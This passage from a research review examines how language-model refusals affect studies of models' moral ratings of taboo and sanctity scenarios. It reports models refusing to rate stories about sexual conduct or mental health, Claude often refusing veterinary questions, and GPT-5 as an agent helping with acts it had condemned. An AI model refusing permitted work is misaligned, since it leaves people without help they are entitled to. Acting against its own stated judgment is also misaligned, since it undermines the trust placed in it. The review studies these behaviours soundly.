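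A model that never refuses would also lose part of its score if it divided its probability among four or five ratings, because the scale has five ratings and the formula counts only three tokens.

The formula makes the distortion possible, but several facts suggest it was not large. Lost probability can only lower a score, yet on average the models rated care, fairness and liberty higher than people did. The two xAI models were closer to the human ratings than most, although Kirgis scored them the same way as OpenAI's. Kirgis scored the other 14 models on written answers, where this problem can't arise.

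In slides on an earlier version of the study, Kirgis counts 2,436 numeric ratings, which equals 21 models times 116 scenarios. Each model without token probabilities then wrote only one answer per scenario, so these models seem to have given a number every time, including for the scenario about the man with the frozen chicken. In the later paper, their scores are averages of ten answers, and the paper doesn't report whether any were unusable.

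Oliver and colleagues give no refusal count either, but they apparently had a rating from every chatbot for every scenario in every round. Six chatbots rating 90 scenarios over five rounds would produce 2,700 ratings. They report 2,580 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of ratings minus one for each quantity the analysis estimates. With a full set of ratings, subtracting 90 for the scenarios and 30 for the differences between chatbots gives exactly 2,580.

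The complete data don't prove that the chatbots never refused. The researchers typed the prompts into the chat windows by hand, and the paper doesn't say what they did if a chatbot declined. If they asked again until they got a number, no refusals would appear in the data. The paper mentions refusal filters only as something to test in future work.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), an older study, lost far more data. It gave models 68 of the vignettes in one prompt, along with a questionnaire about abstract moral values. Each model was run 100 times with the vignettes first and 100 times with the questionnaire first. The study discarded any run with the wrong number of answers or an answer outside the scale, so if a model skipped one story, its ratings of the other 67 in that run were lost too.

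Of Claude 2.1's runs, 41 of the 100 that began with the vignettes were invalid, but only one of the 100 that began with the questionnaire was. Gemini Pro produced three valid runs in total, and Nunes and colleagues excluded Llama 2 because its wordy answers exceeded its length limit. They did not sort the invalid runs by cause, but Gemini's failures looked like formatting errors, since it usually didn't follow the numbering and gave the wrong number of answers.

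Claude's lost runs are harder to explain. Even rare refusals could account for them. If a single refusal invalidated a run, a model that declined each of ten sexual stories 5 percent of the time would lose about 40 percent of its runs. But the order may also have mattered so much because the questionnaire taught Claude the answer format before it reached the vignettes. If refusals were the cause, the remaining runs overrepresent the occasions when Claude did not refuse to rate any story.

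Only one of these studies names sexual conduct as a subject models refused to discuss. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb drawn from Reddit posts, an advice column and everyday stories. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models refused more than the others, and the refusals were generally about controversial topics such as sexual conduct or mental health.

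Galarnyk and colleagues asked the models what share of people would agree with a rule, not whether the rule was right. A model could have answered without giving a moral opinion of its own, so the subject itself, or the explicit wording of some of the posts, is a more likely explanation for the refusals than reluctance to moralize. The researchers did not also ask for the models' own verdicts, so it is not known whether that question would have drawn more refusals.

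### Choosing the worse of two acts

Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two violations was worse, so their results rank the moral foundations against each other but don't show how often models condemn a violation. A model could judge the corpse scenario worse than a woman throwing her cat across a room and still excuse both if asked about each separately.

Sanctity had the least consistent rank of any foundation, and was the worst kind of violation in some rankings and the least bad in others. In one set of scenarios, the sanctity violation was a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. Grok ranked it second of seven, but last when the researchers swapped the order within each pair.

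Averaging hid the differences between sets. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, sanctity ranked second for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and third for DeepSeek and Grok. Llama 4's averages did not form a ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that these models consistently treat sanctity violations as among the worst.

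Sanctity was the most stable foundation for Oliver and the least stable for Wasson. The two results are compatible because Oliver repeated the same questions in a different order, while Wasson changed which act came first and what it was compared with. A model can rate an act 4 every time and still answer inconsistently when asked whether it is worse than cheating in a marathon, so highly stable ratings across repeated rounds are weak evidence of a model's moral priorities.

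The study also offers the best check on refusals, because nearly all the probability fell on the two permitted answers. The average share was lowest in Llama 4, at 98.4 percent, and reached 99.99 percent in GPT-5.2. These averages leave little room for refusals, even ones concentrated on a few stories. Each model received 252 prompts, so the missing probability adds up to about four complete refusals for Llama 4 and a fortieth of one for GPT-5.2. The corpse scenario appeared in 12 of those prompts, so even if Llama 4 had refused four of them, it would have answered the other eight.

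The best evidence that models will judge a corpse story without refusing covers only five models and a prompt that demanded a single number. The test did not include the models that seem most likely to refuse, such as Claude, which often refused Huang's veterinary questions.

### Condemning an act and helping with it

A second experiment in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* ran GPT-5 as an agent, able to perform tasks as well as talk, and compared its verdicts on taboo acts with its behavior. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently complied with direct requests to help someone carry them out. It always refused in a control scenario where the user stated a malicious purpose.

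GPT-5's refusals to help reflected malice in the request more than wrongness in the act. A researcher who treated refusals as a stand-in for condemnation would have concluded that GPT-5 approved of many acts it had condemned. *Blind Refusal* found the opposite mismatch. Models often declined to help people get around unjust rules, so the same method would have overstated how much they condemned.

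The dead dog study presents the gap as a safety problem because a model's moral judgments don't reliably restrain its actions. A more charitable reading is that, if the acts in the stories are harmless, a model could call them wrong and still leave the choice to the user, much as the university students in Philadelphia called some acts wrong without wanting anyone punished. The abstract doesn't give enough information to tell which reading fits GPT-5's replies better.

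### How far refusals could change the results

The studies differ so much in how they handle missing verdicts that their results are difficult to combine.

| Study | Answers allowed | Result on taboo or sanctity stories | Missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Good, bad or neutral | All five stories condemned | Not possible |
| Nunes and colleagues | 68 ratings in one reply | Tested consistency, not severity | Invalid runs counted, causes not sorted |
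| Galarnyk and colleagues | Share of people who would agree | No verdict requested | Refusals reported separately |
| Kirgis | Rating from 0 to 4 | Sanctity rated more mildly than by people | Not mentioned |
| *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* | Not given in the abstract | Slightly milder than people | No count in the abstract |
| Oliver and colleagues | Rating and one-sentence reason | Sanctity averages from 2.36 to 2.92 | No count, but the statistics imply a full set |
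| Wasson and colleagues | "1" or "2" | Sanctity ranked inconsistently | Probability of the two answers reported |

Huang flagged refusals, left them unscored and reported them, which shows that better reporting is feasible even in a very large study. Every planned call went through, so a log of successful calls would have shown no missing data.

The table contains no evidence that refusals have inflated condemnation in recent models. If researchers had counted many refusals as condemnations, the models should have looked harsher than people, and mostly they look milder. But the mildness could be partly an artifact of dropping refusals. If a study had dropped them and arrived at Gemini's sanctity average of 2.36, the true average would reach the human 2.8 only if the model had refused 27 percent of the time and every missing rating would have been a 4. For Mistral's 2.74, 5 percent would be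 enough. A fair number of unreported refusals would therefore not close a gap as large as Gemini's, but they might close one as small as Mistral's.

Forcing a chatbot to answer could produce the opposite error. If it rated one story in ten a 4 merely because the subject was sexual, and would otherwise have given a 2, its average would be 0.2 too high. Oliver's instruction not to hedge makes this more likely, and the error can occur even when the chatbot rates every story.

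The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of separate results for the sexual taboo stories. The sanctity averages combine sexual acts with non-sexual ones, such as the pizza in the morgue, and none of the papers separately reports how severely models rated the corpse scenario. The Moral Foundations Vignettes don't include sex between adult siblings. The closest published result is Delphi's verdict on two siblings kissing, but Delphi also gave a negative verdict on ketchup on salad. Even the newest model tested, GPT-5.2, is no longer current.

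Part of this gap would be easy to fill. Oliver and colleagues have published all the chatbots' raw replies, so anyone could extract the ratings for the sexual scenarios and check the text for signs of refusal. The Julie and Mark story would require new data.
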